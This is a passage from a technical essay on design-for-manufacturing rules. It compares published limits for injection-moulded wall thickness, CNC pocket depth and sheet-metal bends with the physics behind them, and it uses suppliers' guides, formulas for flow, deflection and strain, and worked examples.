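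The 0.035 in. figure is probably a copying error rather than a sign of a more cautious shop or a weaker press. In the last row, FacFox gives the minimum as both 0.635 mm and 0.035 in., but 0.635 mm is 0.025 in. The next line down in these tables is polystyrene, whose minimum is 0.035 in., so somebody probably copied the wrong line. Protolabs notes that it adapted its table from another website. The other rows are nearly identical from one firm to the next, apart from slips such as a polycarbonate minimum of 0.11 mm in *Design for Mouldability*, where the rest have about 1 mm. The tables are therefore weak evidence of physical limits where they agree and of a shop's caution where they differ.

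The tables also leave out flow length, the variable that matters most in the formula. Protomold partly makes up for this by warning against using the minimum on large parts. FirstMold's *PC Injection Molding FAQ* suggests 1 mm polycarbonate walls for a box of 250 × 250 × 300 mm. From a gate in the middle of the base, the melt would have to flow at least 425 mm to reach the rim. Fictiv puts the longest flow in polycarbonate at 30 to 100 times the wall thickness, which is 100 mm at best for a 1 mm wall. The box might be possible with many gates, but weld lines, which are often weak and visible, would form wherever two streams of melt meet.

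Fictiv's flow ratios are more useful than a minimum thickness alone. For polypropylene it gives 200 to 300, so a 150 mm flow needs a wall of 0.5 to 0.75 mm, in line with the 0.67 mm calculated above. But a plastic's ratio rises with wall thickness, as both versions of the formula predict. In BASF's polysulfone spirals it rose from 90 at 1 mm to 152 at 2.5 mm. A ratio measured on a thick wall will therefore overestimate the flow in a thin one.

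PlasticsToday's advice for nylon may err in the opposite direction. It recommends 0.040 in (1.0 mm) for about 10 inches of flow and gives 0.190 in (4.8 mm) as a workable wall for a part 48 inches long, so thickness grows roughly in proportion to length. Starting from the shorter part, the formula gives 2.2 mm for the longer one, or 2.9 mm with n = ⅓. The extra thickness could be caution, or it could be meant to keep a part over a metre long from bending.

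Stiffness and strength probably affect the moulders' minimums too. On Fictiv's list, polystyrene flows 200 to 250 times the wall thickness and acetal 100 to 200 times, yet polystyrene has the higher recommended minimum, 0.89 mm compared with 0.76 mm. Polystyrene is brittle, so a thin wall may crack when somebody squeezes it, even if the plastic filled the mould completely.

### Thin-wall moulding

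Moulders who specialise in thin parts test how thin a wall they can fill. In *Effect of Process Parameters on Flow Length and Flash Formation*, Eladl, Mostafa and colleagues (2018) moulded small polypropylene and ABS plates with four fingers, each 15 mm long and 3 mm wide. The fingers 0.7 and 0.5 mm thick filled to about the same length. At 0.3 mm, the filled length depended on the settings and was very short when injection speed and holding pressure were both low. At 0.1 mm, the plastic flowed no further than about 5.5 mm under any combination of settings.

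Scaled down from the polypropylene example, the formula predicts a flow length of 3.4 mm in a 0.1 mm wall, or 8.7 mm with n = ⅓. The measured figure falls between these, although the conditions were different. The formula also shows why speed becomes a problem, since a 0.3 mm wall freezes in about 0.06 seconds and a 0.1 mm wall in about 0.007 seconds. The machine has to bring the melt up to speed almost instantly, and a press with ample pressure can still be too slow to do this.

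Heating the mould makes a much larger difference. As the mould's temperature approaches the freezing temperature of the plastic, the logarithm in C grows without limit, and so does the time available for filling. Do and colleagues built a mould insert that an electric current heats from within. It took three seconds to reach 180 °C, which is above the melting point of polypropylene. With the insert at that temperature, the plastic flowed 44 mm in a 0.2 mm slot and 85 mm in a 0.4 mm slot. At 250 to 300 °C, it nearly filled the full 100 mm at every thickness.

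At 180 °C, doubling the thickness almost exactly doubled the flow, as the slot equation predicts when nothing freezes and the machine pushes for a fixed time, here 1.5 seconds. Because filling no longer has to finish before the material freezes, it is reasonable to call this a different process from ordinary moulding, just as gun drilling differs from ordinary drilling. The mould then has to cool before the part can come out, and Do and colleagues allowed 40 seconds for that, a long time for a part less than a millimetre thick.

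### Walls that are too thick

The same tables set maximum wall thicknesses for two largely unrelated reasons, one of which is physical. The outside of a thick wall freezes first, and the inside shrinks later. If the skin is still soft, the shrinking core pulls it inwards and leaves a dent called a sink mark. If the skin is stiff, the core pulls itself apart and leaves a void. Stratasys describes the related problem of warping, where a thick section keeps shrinking after the thinner sections around it have set, and recommends making ribs 50 to 60% as thick as the wall they stand on.

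Holding pressure reduces sinking, but only until the gate freezes. The maximum wall thickness therefore depends on the gate and the plastic. Protolabs' *Injection Molding Wall Thickness Guidelines* recommends acrylic over polycarbonate for thick optical parts because acrylic is less prone to sinks and voids.

The other objection to a thick wall is the cost of cooling it. The cooling time follows the formula for freezing, with Tₛ replaced by the temperature at which the part is firm enough to eject. Doubling the wall thickness quadruples the cooling time, according to Autodesk's *Cooling system equations*. Skill-Lync's *Cooling System Design* gives rough figures of 8 seconds for a 2 mm wall and 32 seconds for 4 mm. By the same scaling, a 10 mm wall would need 200 seconds. Autodesk says cooling usually takes about 80% of the cycle, so it accounts for most of the time the customer pays for at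 the shop's hourly rate. The cooling time is a process limit, since no other shop with the same mould temperature could avoid it, but the longest cooling time a shop will accept is shop policy.

Recommended maximum wall thicknesses for nylon differ by more than a factor of two. PlasticsToday advises against walls over 0.250 in (6.4 mm) because of voids, stress and uncontrollable shrinkage, while Protolabs sets its maximum at 0.115 in (2.9 mm). A wall at the higher limit takes almost five times as long to cool, which may explain some of the gap, but a firm that sells parts also has to worry about sink marks that a customer would reject.

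### Thin walls in cast metal

Molten metal also has to fill its mould before it freezes. Liquid aluminium is about as runny as water, so viscosity hardly restricts it, but surface tension does, because the metal does not wet the mould and resists entering a narrow gap. The pressure needed to force it in is about 2γ/h, where γ is the surface tension (roughly 0.9 N/m for aluminium) and h is the width of the gap. For a 1 mm gap this is 1,800 Pa, the pressure under a column of aluminium nearly 80 mm high, and a foundry pouring by gravity may not have much more than that available. In plastics, the pressure needed to overcome surface tension is less than a millionth of the injection pressure.

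Metal also loses heat far faster than plastic, so a thin stream may freeze within a fraction of a second of entering the mould. Die-casting machines inject the metal at tens of megapascals, which easily overcomes the surface tension and can produce walls about a millimetre thick. Heat loss then sets the minimum thickness, so die casters inject the metal in a few hundredths of a second to fill the mould before it freezes.

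## Tool access and pocket depth in machined parts

A milling machine cuts a part from a solid block. A motor spins a cutter called an end mill, which has sharp teeth along its sides and tip, and the machine moves it through the metal to shave off chips. Computers control almost all milling machines, so suppliers call the work CNC (computer numerical control) machining. Shops use it to make engine parts, camera bodies, brackets and the moulds for most plastic parts.

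Design guides for milled parts usually warn against deep pockets, meaning recesses with walls on all sides. The warning combines three limits. The cutter and its holder have to fit without hitting the part, the cutter has to be stiff enough to work at that depth, and the shop has to own a suitable cutter and machine.

### Where a cutter can reach

A spinning cutter sweeps out a cylinder, so it leaves a curve where two upright walls of a pocket meet. The curve's radius can't be smaller than the cutter's. In a square corner, a 6 mm cutter leaves a radius of at least 3 mm, with at least 1.2 mm of metal between the curve and the point where the walls would have met. The edge around the floor can be sharp, because many end mills have flat tips. If a recess is open on one side, a shop can sometimes turn the part, cut from the open side, and use the flat tip to sharpen an upright corner, though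 this rounds a different edge. This doesn't work in a closed pocket, because the walls block the cutter from the side.

Checking whether the rest of the tool clears the part takes more work. A program needs the shape of the part, the outline of the tool and holder, and a list of directions from which the tool may approach. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepMill*, describe one way to do the calculation. The program covers the part's surface with thousands of evenly spaced points. It picks one point and one direction, then rotates the part so that the tool stands upright with its tip on the point. For every other point, it finds the height z above the tip and the distance r from the tool's axis. If T(z) is the tool's radius at that height, the tool hits the part wherever

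r < T(z)

A point is inaccessible if the tool hits something when approaching from every direction. With n points and m directions, the program may need mn² checks, or more than 7 billion for 7,000 points and 150 directions.

Zhong and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which points on a shape a cutter can reach, without running the full calculation. They trained it on the results of that calculation for more than 5,000 computer-designed shapes, each paired with a round-ended cutter of random size. The network also predicts which tenth of the points do most to block the cutter from reaching others, so that a designer can see which wall to move.

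| Test shapes | Agreement with the calculation on reachability | Network's time | Calculation's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-designed parts, 7,000 vertices | 96.3% | 0.01 s | 4.0 s |
| Computer-designed parts, 15,000 vertices | 96.3% | 0.01 s | 17.3 s |
| Free-form shapes, 15,000 vertices | 93.2% | 0.02 s | 19.8 s |
| Complex parts, over 100,000 vertices | 90.5% | 0.04 s | 137 s |

Zhong and colleagues also trained a version of the network without cutter data. On ordinary parts, it agreed with the calculation at 93.2% of points, compared with 96.3% for the full network, so the part's shape alone is enough to predict most of the results. With cutters about twice as long as any in the training set, agreement fell to 80.9% for the version without cutter data and 92.8% for the full network.

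The full network was also much worse at finding the blocking points for those long cutters. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed points and false alarms, was 0.54, compared with 0.89 for cutters like those in the training set. Adding more than 3,000 examples with long cutters raised it to 0.88. The network is faster than the geometric calculation but somewhat less general, because the calculation needs no new examples when a shop buys a longer cutter.

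These percentages measure agreement with a calculation that simplifies milling. The calculation treats the machine above the tool as infinitely wide, so a tall post at the far end of a part counts as a collision even if a real machine would miss it. It also assumes that cutters never bend, and it spaces the 150 directions about 12 degrees apart, so it could miss a narrow tilted hole.

### Why long cutters bend

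A cutter sticks out of its holder like a diving board, and the metal pushes sideways on its tip with a force F. At a distance x from the tip, the bending moment is Fx. A short piece of the tool there, of length dx, bends through an angle Fx dx / (EI), where E is the stiffness of the tool's material and I describes how well its cross-section resists bending. Everything between that piece and the tip swings through the same angle, which moves the tip sideways by x times the angle. Adding up all the pieces over the length L gives the deflection at the tip:

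δ = ∫₀ᴸ Fx² / (EI) dx = FL³ / (3EI)

For a solid round bar of diameter d, I = πd⁴/64. Doubling the length therefore makes the tip move eight times as far, while doubling the diameter reduces the movement to a sixteenth.

Most end mills in production shops are made of tungsten carbide, which has a Young's modulus of around 600 GPa, about three times that of steel. If a 6 mm carbide cutter is treated as a solid bar, a 50 N force moves its tip by 0.0025 mm when it sticks out 18 mm and by 0.094 mm when it sticks out 60 mm. Xometry's *CNC Machining Design Guide* (2023) gives ±0.1 mm as the starting point for general tolerances, so the longer cutter's deflection is nearly as large as the allowed error. A real cutter bends more than a solid bar because its flutes remove metal. If it is only as stiff as a solid bar with 80% of its diameter, the deflection at 60 mm is about 0.23 mm.

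A machinist can still cut a 60 mm deep pocket by taking thinner cuts. Keeping the tool's deflection at 0.0025 mm would mean reducing the cutting force from 50 N to about 1.4 N, which would make the job very slow. The force can only fall so far, because the edge rubs instead of cutting when the chip is too thin. Above that limit, the tool's stiffness determines how much time each extra millimetre of depth adds.

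The formula also helps to explain why guides give depth as a multiple of the cutter's diameter. It can be rewritten as

δ = (64F / 3πE) × (L/d)³ / d

At a fixed L/d, the deflection stays the same if the force grows in proportion to the diameter. That proportionality is a reasonable approximation, since shops take heavier cuts with larger tools. The formula doesn't set a limit at any particular L/d, such as 4 or 6.

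A tapered cutter can reach deeper because it is thickest near the holder, where the bending moment is greatest. If a cutter widens evenly from 6 mm at the tip to 12 mm at the holder, the same calculation gives one-eighth of the deflection of a straight 6 mm cutter. If the cutter is 60 mm long, the pocket walls must slope by about 3 degrees to make room for it. The moulds described earlier can have such walls because the plastic parts need draft anyway.

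The part can bend too, because an upright wall is a cantilever whose deflection grows with the cube of its height-to-thickness ratio. Protolabs' *Definitive Guide to CNC Machining* gives a minimum feature thickness of 0.5 mm and a maximum depth of 51 mm, but warns against assuming that a ribbed heatsink can have both. A wall 51 mm tall is a thousand times as flexible as one 5.1 mm tall of the same thickness, so a minimum thickness is of little use without the height it applies to.

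### Chatter

If a cutter vibrates, each tooth leaves a slightly wavy surface. The next tooth cuts through the waves, so its chip varies in thickness and the force on the tool rises and falls. This can make the tool vibrate harder, which leaves bigger waves. Machinists call this chatter, which Onshape's *CNC Machining 101* describes as the tool rapidly bending and bouncing. Chatter spoils the surface and can break the cutter.

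Whether the vibration grows or dies away depends on the width of the cut, that is, the length of cutting edge in the metal. For a tool with one tooth cutting at a time that vibrates in only one direction, the widest cut that is stable at every speed is

b = 2kζ(1 + ζ) / K

The stiffness k is F/δ, or 3EI/L³, so it falls with the cube of the length. The damping ratio ζ measures how quickly the vibration dies away, and K is the cutting force per square millimetre of chip. With 3% damping and K = 2,000 N/mm², a reasonable value for steel, the 6 mm cutter can take a cut about 0.6 mm wide at 18 mm reach but only 0.016 mm at 60 mm.

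Wider cuts are possible at certain speeds. If the teeth pass in step with the vibration, each one follows the waves left by the last, and the chip keeps an even thickness. The 60 mm cutter, treated as a plain rod in a perfectly rigid holder, vibrates about 1,500 times a second. With two teeth, it would run in step at 45,000 revolutions per minute, and with less benefit at 22,500 or 15,000. Five Flute's *CNC Machining DFM* puts the top speeds of typical job-shop machines between 8,000 and 15,000, so only the fastest could reach even the lowest of these speeds. The holder and the machine also flex, so a shop has to find the best speed by testing each machine, even if two are the same model.

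Giving corners a larger radius than the cutter's also reduces chatter. When a 6 mm cutter enters a corner of exactly 3 mm radius, much more of its edge suddenly meets metal, and the force jumps. Xometry recommends a corner radius 1.3 times the cutter's, or 3.9 mm for this tool, so that the cutter can turn gradually. The jump in force comes from physics, but the factor of 1.3 is a practical compromise.

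### What the shop owns

A three-axis machine moves the cutter in straight lines and always approaches the part from the same direction. To cut another side, somebody has to turn the part and clamp it again, which takes time and introduces a small alignment error. Hubs' *How to design parts for CNC machining* calls three or four turns acceptable and more than that excessive. A five-axis machine adds two rotations, so it can approach the part from many angles without anyone reclamping it.

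A part's shape determines the directions from which a cutting tool must reach its features, but the tool can only approach from directions the machine allows. In *Machining process sequencing and machine assignment in generative feature-based CAPP*, Deja and Siemiatkowski describe a planning method that groups features by their access directions, positions and tolerances before choosing a machine, then combines the groups to suit the machines available.

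Because of an equipment limit, Protolabs' automated factory machines only the top and bottom of parts larger than 254 by 178 mm. If a designer lengthens a bracket from 240 to 260 mm, the factory may therefore no longer make a hole in its side, although the hole is no harder to drill.

Size limits vary widely for similar reasons. Xometry's 2023 guide for its Turkish site allows milled parts up to 2,000 × 750 × 600 mm. Its *CNC Guide V3.5*, an older American edition, lists machines with a travel of 1,626 × 813 × 965 mm and says the part must be shorter than the vertical travel to leave room for the tool. On its three-axis machines, Protolabs accepts aluminium parts up to 559 × 356 × 95 mm, but limits ABS, acetal and nylon parts to a thickness of 19 mm. Plastics are easy to cut, so stiffness can't explain the thinner limit. It more likely comes from the thickness of the plates Protolabs stocks.

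The shop also has to hold the part while machining it. According to Five Flute, shops most often use a vice, which clamps with hundreds of pounds of force. If the first operation hollows out the part, the vice may squeeze it out of shape during the second. The shop can cut special jaws to fit, but that adds work before production starts.

The maximum depth of a hole can change abruptly depending on which tools are available. MISUMI's *Standards for Different Hole and Pocket Types* lists the depths that the Japanese supplier's website will price automatically. In its example for low-carbon steel, a hole 12.9 mm wide can be 200 mm deep, but a hole 13.1 mm wide can be only 48 mm deep. MISUMI drills the narrower hole and mills the wider one. According to Xometry, standard metric drills come in steps of 0.1 mm up to 13 mm and usually 0.5 mm after that, so 13.1 mm falls between sizes. The list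 of drill sizes, a standard that shops share, therefore probably determines which process MISUMI uses and how deep the hole can be.

Protolabs mills most holes instead of drilling them, so that one tool can cut holes, slots and pockets. Its guide warns that holes much deeper than six diameters are difficult to make, while Hubs and Xometry give the more familiar figure of ten diameters for drilled holes. Both figures can be sensible because they apply to different tools.

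### Comparing suppliers' depth limits

Some suppliers relate a pocket's depth to its width and others to its corner radius, so it is hard to see how much their limits differ. Hubs, a marketplace now owned by Protolabs and trading as Protolabs Network, has published two different rules for the corner radius. The table applies the rules in five suppliers' documents to the same steel pocket, with a corner radius of 3.5 mm.

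| Publisher | Rule | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | Radius at least a third of the depth | 10.5 mm |
| Protolabs Network | Radius at least a quarter of the depth | 14 mm |
| Xometry | Radius a quarter of the depth, or an eighth at extra cost | 14 mm, or 28 mm |
| MISUMI | Depth listed for each range of radii | 30 mm |
| Protolabs | 2 inches from either side | 50.8 mm at most, less if the cutter can't reach |

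Under the same force, the same cutter would bend 23 times as far at a reach of 30 mm as at 10.5 mm. The metal and the mechanics are the same at every shop, so the shops' depth figures differ mostly because they serve different purposes. Hubs and Xometry recommend depths that are quick and cheap to cut, whereas MISUMI lists the greatest depth its website will quote without a person checking the drawing. Hubs allows up to 30 cutter diameters with special tooling, although its own example, 35 cm deep with a one-inch cutter, is only about 14 diameters.

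The sources agree more closely on the higher limits for steel than on the recommendations. A 6 mm cutter fits the corner in the table, so MISUMI's 30 mm is five diameters, and its limits for larger corners have the same ratio. Dassault Systèmes' *CNC Milling Finishing and Design Guidelines* also gives five diameters for steel. Five Flute advises a maximum of six, beyond which most shops would have to buy special cutters, and finds ten difficult with any cutter. It also calls the usual depth rules arbitrary, and the formula indeed doesn't yield five or six. Those numbers may reflect the lengths that toolmakers sell. But because of the cube in the formula, each extra diameter of depth adds more deflection than the last, so a limit somewhere in this region isn't surprising.

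Differences between materials provide a better test of the stiffness formula. If the permitted deflection stays the same, the depth should vary inversely with the cube root of the cutting force. Cutting aluminium takes roughly a third of the force needed for steel, so the cutter should reach 44% deeper. For corners over 10 mm in radius, MISUMI allows 150 mm in aluminium and 100 mm in steel, or 50% more, but for smaller corners it gives the same depths for both metals. Dassault Systèmes and Protolabs' *Design Essentials for CNC Machining* (2018) both allow twice the depth in aluminium, which the formula would explain only if steel required eight times the force. Easier chip removal in aluminium or rounding of the recommended depths may account for the rest of the difference.

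The formula also only partly explains the limit for stainless steel. MISUMI limits pocket depth in stainless to four tool diameters, compared with five for ordinary steel. The formula would justify that reduction if stainless took almost twice as much force to cut. The difference in force is usually smaller, but stainless also hardens as the tool cuts it and makes the cutting edge hotter.

Suppliers even disagree on whether pockets can be deeper in plastic than in steel. Dassault Systèmes allows a depth of 15 tool diameters in plastic, three times its limit for steel, which is consistent with plastic's low cutting force. MISUMI allows only about three, fewer than in steel. Tool bending can't explain MISUMI's limit. The reason may be that soft plastic flexes away from the cutter and can melt against it, or that MISUMI keeps shorter cutters for plastic parts.

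MISUMI's smallest corners are another exception. A corner with a radius just over 0.75 mm can be up to 15 mm deep, which is ten times the diameter of a 1.5 mm cutter. Small cutters are no stiffer than large ones at the same ratio of length to diameter, so MISUMI probably stocks long cutters in those sizes and accepts that they cut slowly.

### Sharp corners by spark erosion

Xometry recommends corner radii above 0.5 mm, although it mentions cutters with a radius of 0.25 mm. No shop can cut a perfectly sharp corner in a closed pocket with an end mill, so the rounded corner looks like an absolute limit.

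Spark erosion, also called electrical discharge machining or EDM, removes metal with electric sparks instead of a spinning cutter. Hubs' *How do you deal with sharp corners in CNC machining?* describes two versions. In sinker EDM, a shaped electrode moves towards the part in an insulating liquid such as oil, and sparks between them erode the metal. The electrode's outside corners, which are easy to mill sharp, form the inside corners of the pocket. In wire EDM, a thin wire passes through the part and cuts it like a cheese wire, but using sparks.

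Hubs says spark erosion can produce inside corners with a radius of 0.02 mm. Because the electrode never touches the part, there is almost no cutting force to bend a long tool or start chatter, and the hardness of the metal doesn't matter. However, the part must conduct electricity, the process is slow, and the surface comes out fairly rough. When the electrode is a wire, it leaves a corner radius equal to the wire's radius plus the width of the spark gap, or about 0.15 mm for ordinary wire 0.25 mm in diameter. A blind pocket, which has a floor, needs a shaped electrode instead, and the shop has to make it first.

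The rounded corner is a limit of milling with an end mill, so if a drawing specifies a sharp corner, the shop has to use a different process. Suppliers often leave "if milled" out of the rule because they sell milling.

Protolabs Network treats spark erosion as a last resort because of its cost. If a customer's model has sharp corners, the supplier may first suggest a larger radius, then a "dogbone", a small round notch cut into each corner so that a square part will fit. A cutter of radius R just reaches the point where the walls would meet if the notch is centred R/√2 from each wall. According to Protolabs' 2018 guide, notches 6.35 mm wide allow pockets about 32 mm deep, again five diameters.

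Spark erosion doesn't remove every access limit, because the electrode still has to reach the surface it erodes. No process that removes material from the outside can make a hollow space with no opening. A 3D printer can build one in metal, but the unused powder stays trapped inside.

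## Bend radius and flange length in sheet metal

Computer cases, brackets and ventilation ducts usually start as flat sheets of metal. A laser cuts the outline, and a machine called a press brake bends it along straight lines. An L-shaped bracket in 3.2 mm (⅛ in.) sheet of 5052-H32, an aluminium alloy that many fabricators prefer for bent parts, has one bend that must satisfy two rules. The inside radius must be large enough that the metal doesn't crack, so this rule starts from the metal. The flanges, the flat legs on either side of the bend, must be long enough for the press brake to hold, and that length depends on the shop's tools.

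The press brake pushes a long blade, called the punch, down onto a sheet lying across a V-shaped groove in a steel block, called the die. In air bending, the most flexible method, the sheet touches only the tip of the punch and the two shoulders of the groove. Because the sheet never reaches the bottom of the groove, the operator can make many angles with the same tools by changing how far the punch travels.

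When the punch lifts, the bend opens slightly, an effect called springback. The textbook *Metal Forming* first considers bending an ideal metal that doesn't harden as it deforms. Bending a sheet of this metal with thickness t, stiffness E and yield strength Y (the stress at which it starts to deform permanently) takes a moment of Yt²/4 per unit of width. Releasing that moment reduces the curvature by 3Y/(Et). For the bracket, whose inside radius equals its thickness, this is about one degree in a 90-degree bend. Real aluminium hardens and springs back further, so the operator bends past the target angle and lets the metal return to it.

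### How far the metal can stretch

Bending stretches the outside of the sheet and compresses the inside. Suppose the layer halfway through the thickness keeps its length. If the inside radius is r and the bend turns through an angle θ, that layer has a length (r + t/2)θ, while the outer surface has a length (r + t)θ. The strain on the outside, its extra length as a fraction of the original, is therefore

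strain = (t/2) / (r + t/2) = 1 / (2r/t + 1)

How much the outside of a bend stretches depends only on the ratio of bend radius to sheet thickness (t), so guides give minimum radii as multiples of the thickness, such as 1t or 2t. The outside stretches by 33% in a 1t bend and 14% in a 3t bend.

The minimum radius depends on how much strain the metal can take. One measure is the elongation at break from a tensile test, which pulls a bar until it snaps. OSH Cut's *Aluminum 5052 H32* lists 12% for this alloy, which would give a minimum radius of 3.7t, or almost 12 mm. But Protocase's *Bend Radii & Minimum Bend Sizes* offers an inside radius of 1.0 mm in sheet 3.3 mm thick, which stretches the outside by about 62%.

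The tensile figure is so low because it averages the stretch over a long piece of the bar, most of which hardly deforms. Just before breaking, the bar narrows sharply at one point, called the neck, and the metal there stretches much further. A better measure is the reduction of area q, the percentage by which the cross-section at the neck has shrunk when the bar breaks. Metal keeps its volume as it stretches, so its length at the neck has grown by a factor of 100/(100 − q). The outside of a bend grows by a factor of (r + t)/(r + t/2). Setting these equal gives the textbook rule:

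minimum r = t × (50/q − 1)

The Fabricator's *Minimum inside sheet metal bend radius vs what's recommended* gives a minimum radius of four times the sheet thickness (4t) for a steel with a 10% reduction of area. At 50% the minimum falls to zero, and Mas Ayu writes in *BMM3643 Manufacturing Processes* that such a sheet can fold flat onto itself. Protocase's 1.0 mm bend radius would require a reduction of about 38%.

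Published minimum bend radii vary by alloy. The table applies both formulas to the radii for 3.2 mm sheet in American Machine Tools Company's *Minimum Recommended Bend Radius Chart*.

| Alloy and condition | Minimum radius | Strain on the outside | Reduction of area implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5052-O, soft | 4.1 mm | 28% | 22% |
| 2024-O, soft | 5.6 mm | 22% | 18% |
| 2024-T3, heat-treated | 15.7 mm | 9% | 8% |

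Heat treatment makes 2024, an aircraft alloy, much stronger but almost triples its minimum bend radius. The chart recommends these cautious radii for maximum strength, and cracks appear only at tighter ones. Protocase bends harder 5052 to a quarter of the radius that the chart gives for soft 5052.

The tensile test is an imperfect guide to bending, even with the right measure. AHSS Insights' *Bend Testing*, written for users of high-strength steel, says the test cannot determine how far a sheet will bend, because metal fails differently in bending than in tension. In *Bending and Springback of Aluminum Alloy Sheet and Plate*, Rolf and Patrick (1978), of the aluminium maker Alcoa, predicted minimum bend radii from fracture strains measured in either bend or tension tests. They then correlated their equations with air bends in eight combinations of alloy and condition, including 5052-H32.

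By the strain formula, the minimum bend radius should be the same multiple of thickness however thick the sheet is. MetalForming's *Tooling by Design* (2014) says this is roughly true of most steels but not of aluminium. For 5052-H34, a slightly harder condition than the bracket's, it gives a minimum that rises from zero in 0.4 mm sheet to 2t in 3.2 mm sheet. This may be because the heavily stretched layer is deeper in a thick sheet, so a small crack can grow further before it reaches metal under less strain.

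The minimum bend radius also depends on the direction in which the sheet was rolled. Rolling stretches impurities in the metal into long threads. A bend parallel to these threads pulls the metal apart across them, so it cracks more easily and needs a larger radius. The designer can avoid this by turning the part on the sheet, but a shop that packs many parts onto one sheet may want to orient it differently to save metal.

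These effects leave plenty of room for judgement in setting a minimum bend radius. For 6061-T6, a stronger and more brittle alloy, MetalForming gives a minimum of 2.5t for 3.2 mm sheet, while Davis's *What to know about sheet metal bend radius and minimum flange* (2017) recommends at least 6t. According to Emery's *How to design for metal bending*, the fabricator Ponoko won't bend 6061 at all. Xometry's *The Basics of Bending Sheet Metal* recommends at least 1t for every metal. The need for a minimum radius comes from a process limit, but each of these numbers also includes someone's safety margin.

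### The shortest flange

The sheet has to rest on both shoulders of the die throughout the bend. If a flange is too short, its edge slips off the shoulder and drops into the groove, and the bend comes out crooked. At 90 degrees, each leg slopes at 45 degrees from the shoulder down to the corner. If the opening between the shoulders has width W, the shortest leg, measured along the outside, is

(W/2) / cos 45° = W/√2

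Under the formula in Optimate's *Design information for bending*, a die with a 16 mm opening needs a leg of 11.3 mm, whatever the metal.

Davis says shops usually choose a die opening of five to eight times the sheet's thickness. For the bracket, that means an opening of 16 to 25 mm and a shortest leg of 11 to 18 mm. A narrower die would allow a shorter leg, but the force needed to bend a given sheet is inversely proportional to the opening, so the press may not be strong enough. The die's shoulders would also leave deeper marks.

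The minimum flange lengths that suppliers publish for 5052 depend strongly on the sheet's thickness. The figures in the table come from SendCutSend, Protocase's limits for its press brakes, and the standard rule in Fictiv's *Sheet Metal* that a flange should be at least four times as long as the sheet is thick.

| Sheet thickness | SendCutSend | Protocase | Fictiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 mm | 7.7 mm | 5.1 mm | 6.4 mm |
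| 3.2 mm | 12.1 mm | 12.7 mm | 12.7 mm |
| 4.8 mm | 20.3 mm | 34.9 mm | 19.0 mm |
| 6.4 mm | 34.8 mm | 34.9 mm | 25.4 mm |

Ponoko's minimum flange at 3.2 mm is also half an inch. The shared figure probably reflects similar dies for this common thickness rather than a physical limit. At 4.8 mm, SendCutSend moves to a 25 mm die, while Protocase asks for the same flange as at 6.4 mm, presumably because it bends both thicknesses on one wide die. Suppliers don't all explain where they measure a flange from, so small differences may mean nothing, but a 15 mm difference is far too large to explain that way. The aircraft maker de Havilland was unusually open about where its figures came from, since its table of minimum flanges specifies "in-house equipment".

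A folding machine clamps the sheet and swings one side up. At Protocase, it often needs a longer flange than a press brake does. In 1.6 mm 5052, the minimum is 8.1 mm on the folder and 5.1 mm on the press brake. Davis expects folders to make shorter flanges than press brakes because they have no V-shaped die. Protocase recommends folding for its accuracy.

### How the die affects the radius

In air bending, a wider die opening gives a larger bend radius because the sheet doesn't simply wrap around the punch. The bending moment is greatest under the punch and falls steadily to zero at the die shoulders, so a wider opening makes the sheet bend permanently over a greater length, spreading the same 90 degrees over a longer arc. Fabricators therefore estimate the radius as a percentage of the die opening.

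In *Predicting an air-formed sheet metal inside bend radius*, Benson (2018) answers a reader who was bending the same alloy and thickness as our bracket. The reader wanted a radius of at least 1.5t to avoid cracks, so he switched from a 16 mm die to a 50 mm die. He expected a radius of about 7.5 mm but measured 2.8 mm. Benson scales the radius by the metal's tensile strength, which gives 2.8 mm for the wide die and 0.9 mm for the narrow one. The exact match with the measurement is weaker evidence for his formula than it seems, because Benson says his reference steel forms a radius of 16% of the die opening, but the formula gives 10% for that steel. Using 16% would have predicted 4.4 mm for the reader's aluminium.

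A blunter punch can produce a larger bend radius than the sheet would form by itself. Protocase offers radii of 1.0, 1.3 and 3.2 mm in 3.3 mm 5052 aluminium, all with the same minimum flange, probably by using different punches with the same die. SendCutSend bends 2.3 mm sheet to a radius of 0.8 mm on a 12 mm die, and 2.5 mm sheet to 3.2 mm on a 16 mm die. Such a small difference in thickness can hardly explain a fourfold increase in radius, so the increase must come mostly from the tools.

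A designer can therefore ask for a radius that the metal allows but the shop doesn't offer. In the bracket, a 1.6 mm radius would strain the metal less than Protocase's 1.0 mm bend and falls within Fictiv's range of 0.5t to 1t for 5052, but neither SendCutSend nor Protocase lists it at this thickness. Protocase will consider other radii, possibly with a tooling charge and a longer wait, while SendCutSend's *Plastic and sheet metal bending and forming guidelines* rule out custom radii. These limits are shop policies, since either firm could buy another punch.

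Choosing a larger radius to avoid cracks can also break the flange rule. A designer who follows MetalForming and asks for 2t, or 6.4 mm, would have to move up to Protocase's 9.5 mm radius, which needs a flange of 34.9 mm. If the bracket's short leg is only 25 mm, it is too short for the die. OSH Cut's *Expanded Bending Support* advises customers with this problem to choose a smaller radius. It also describes how the shop's rules changed when it bought a new press brake with taller tools, which allowed much larger side flanges in the same metals.

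### Bend deduction

The shop also has to know how long to cut the flat sheet. Suppose the bracket's legs measure 40 mm and 25 mm along the outside. A 65 mm strip would be too long, because both measurements run to a sharp outer corner, while the metal takes a shorter, curved path. The difference is the bend deduction. For a 90-degree bend,

deduction = 2(r + t) − (π/2)(r + Kt)

The second term is the length of the layer that neither stretches nor shrinks. The K-factor is that layer's depth from the inside surface, as a fraction of the sheet's thickness. It would be 0.5 if the layer stayed in the middle, but bending shifts the layer inwards.

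The table compares the options for the bracket. SendCutSend publishes its bend deduction. Protocase's chart doesn't include one, so the Protocase figures use the formula in a de Havilland standard from Bombardier (1998), which is equivalent to a fixed K-factor of 0.447. The Fictiv figures use the K-factor range Fictiv recommends for soft aluminium, 0.33 to 0.40.

| Fabricator | Inside radius | Shortest flange | Deduction |
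|---|---|---|---|
| SendCutSend | 3.2 mm | 12.1 mm | 5.5 mm |
| Protocase | 1.0 mm | 12.7 mm | 4.7 mm, calculated |
| Protocase | 3.2 mm | 12.7 mm | 5.6 mm, calculated |
| Protocase | 9.5 mm | 34.9 mm | 8.3 mm, calculated |
| Fictiv | 3.2 mm | 12.7 mm | 5.7–6.1 mm, calculated |

With SendCutSend's bend deduction, the flat strip for the bracket is 59.5 mm long. If Protocase bent that strip to its 1.0 mm radius, the two legs would total about 64.2 mm, which is 0.8 mm too short. Davis recommends allowing ±0.25 mm per bend.

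### What a list of dies can supply

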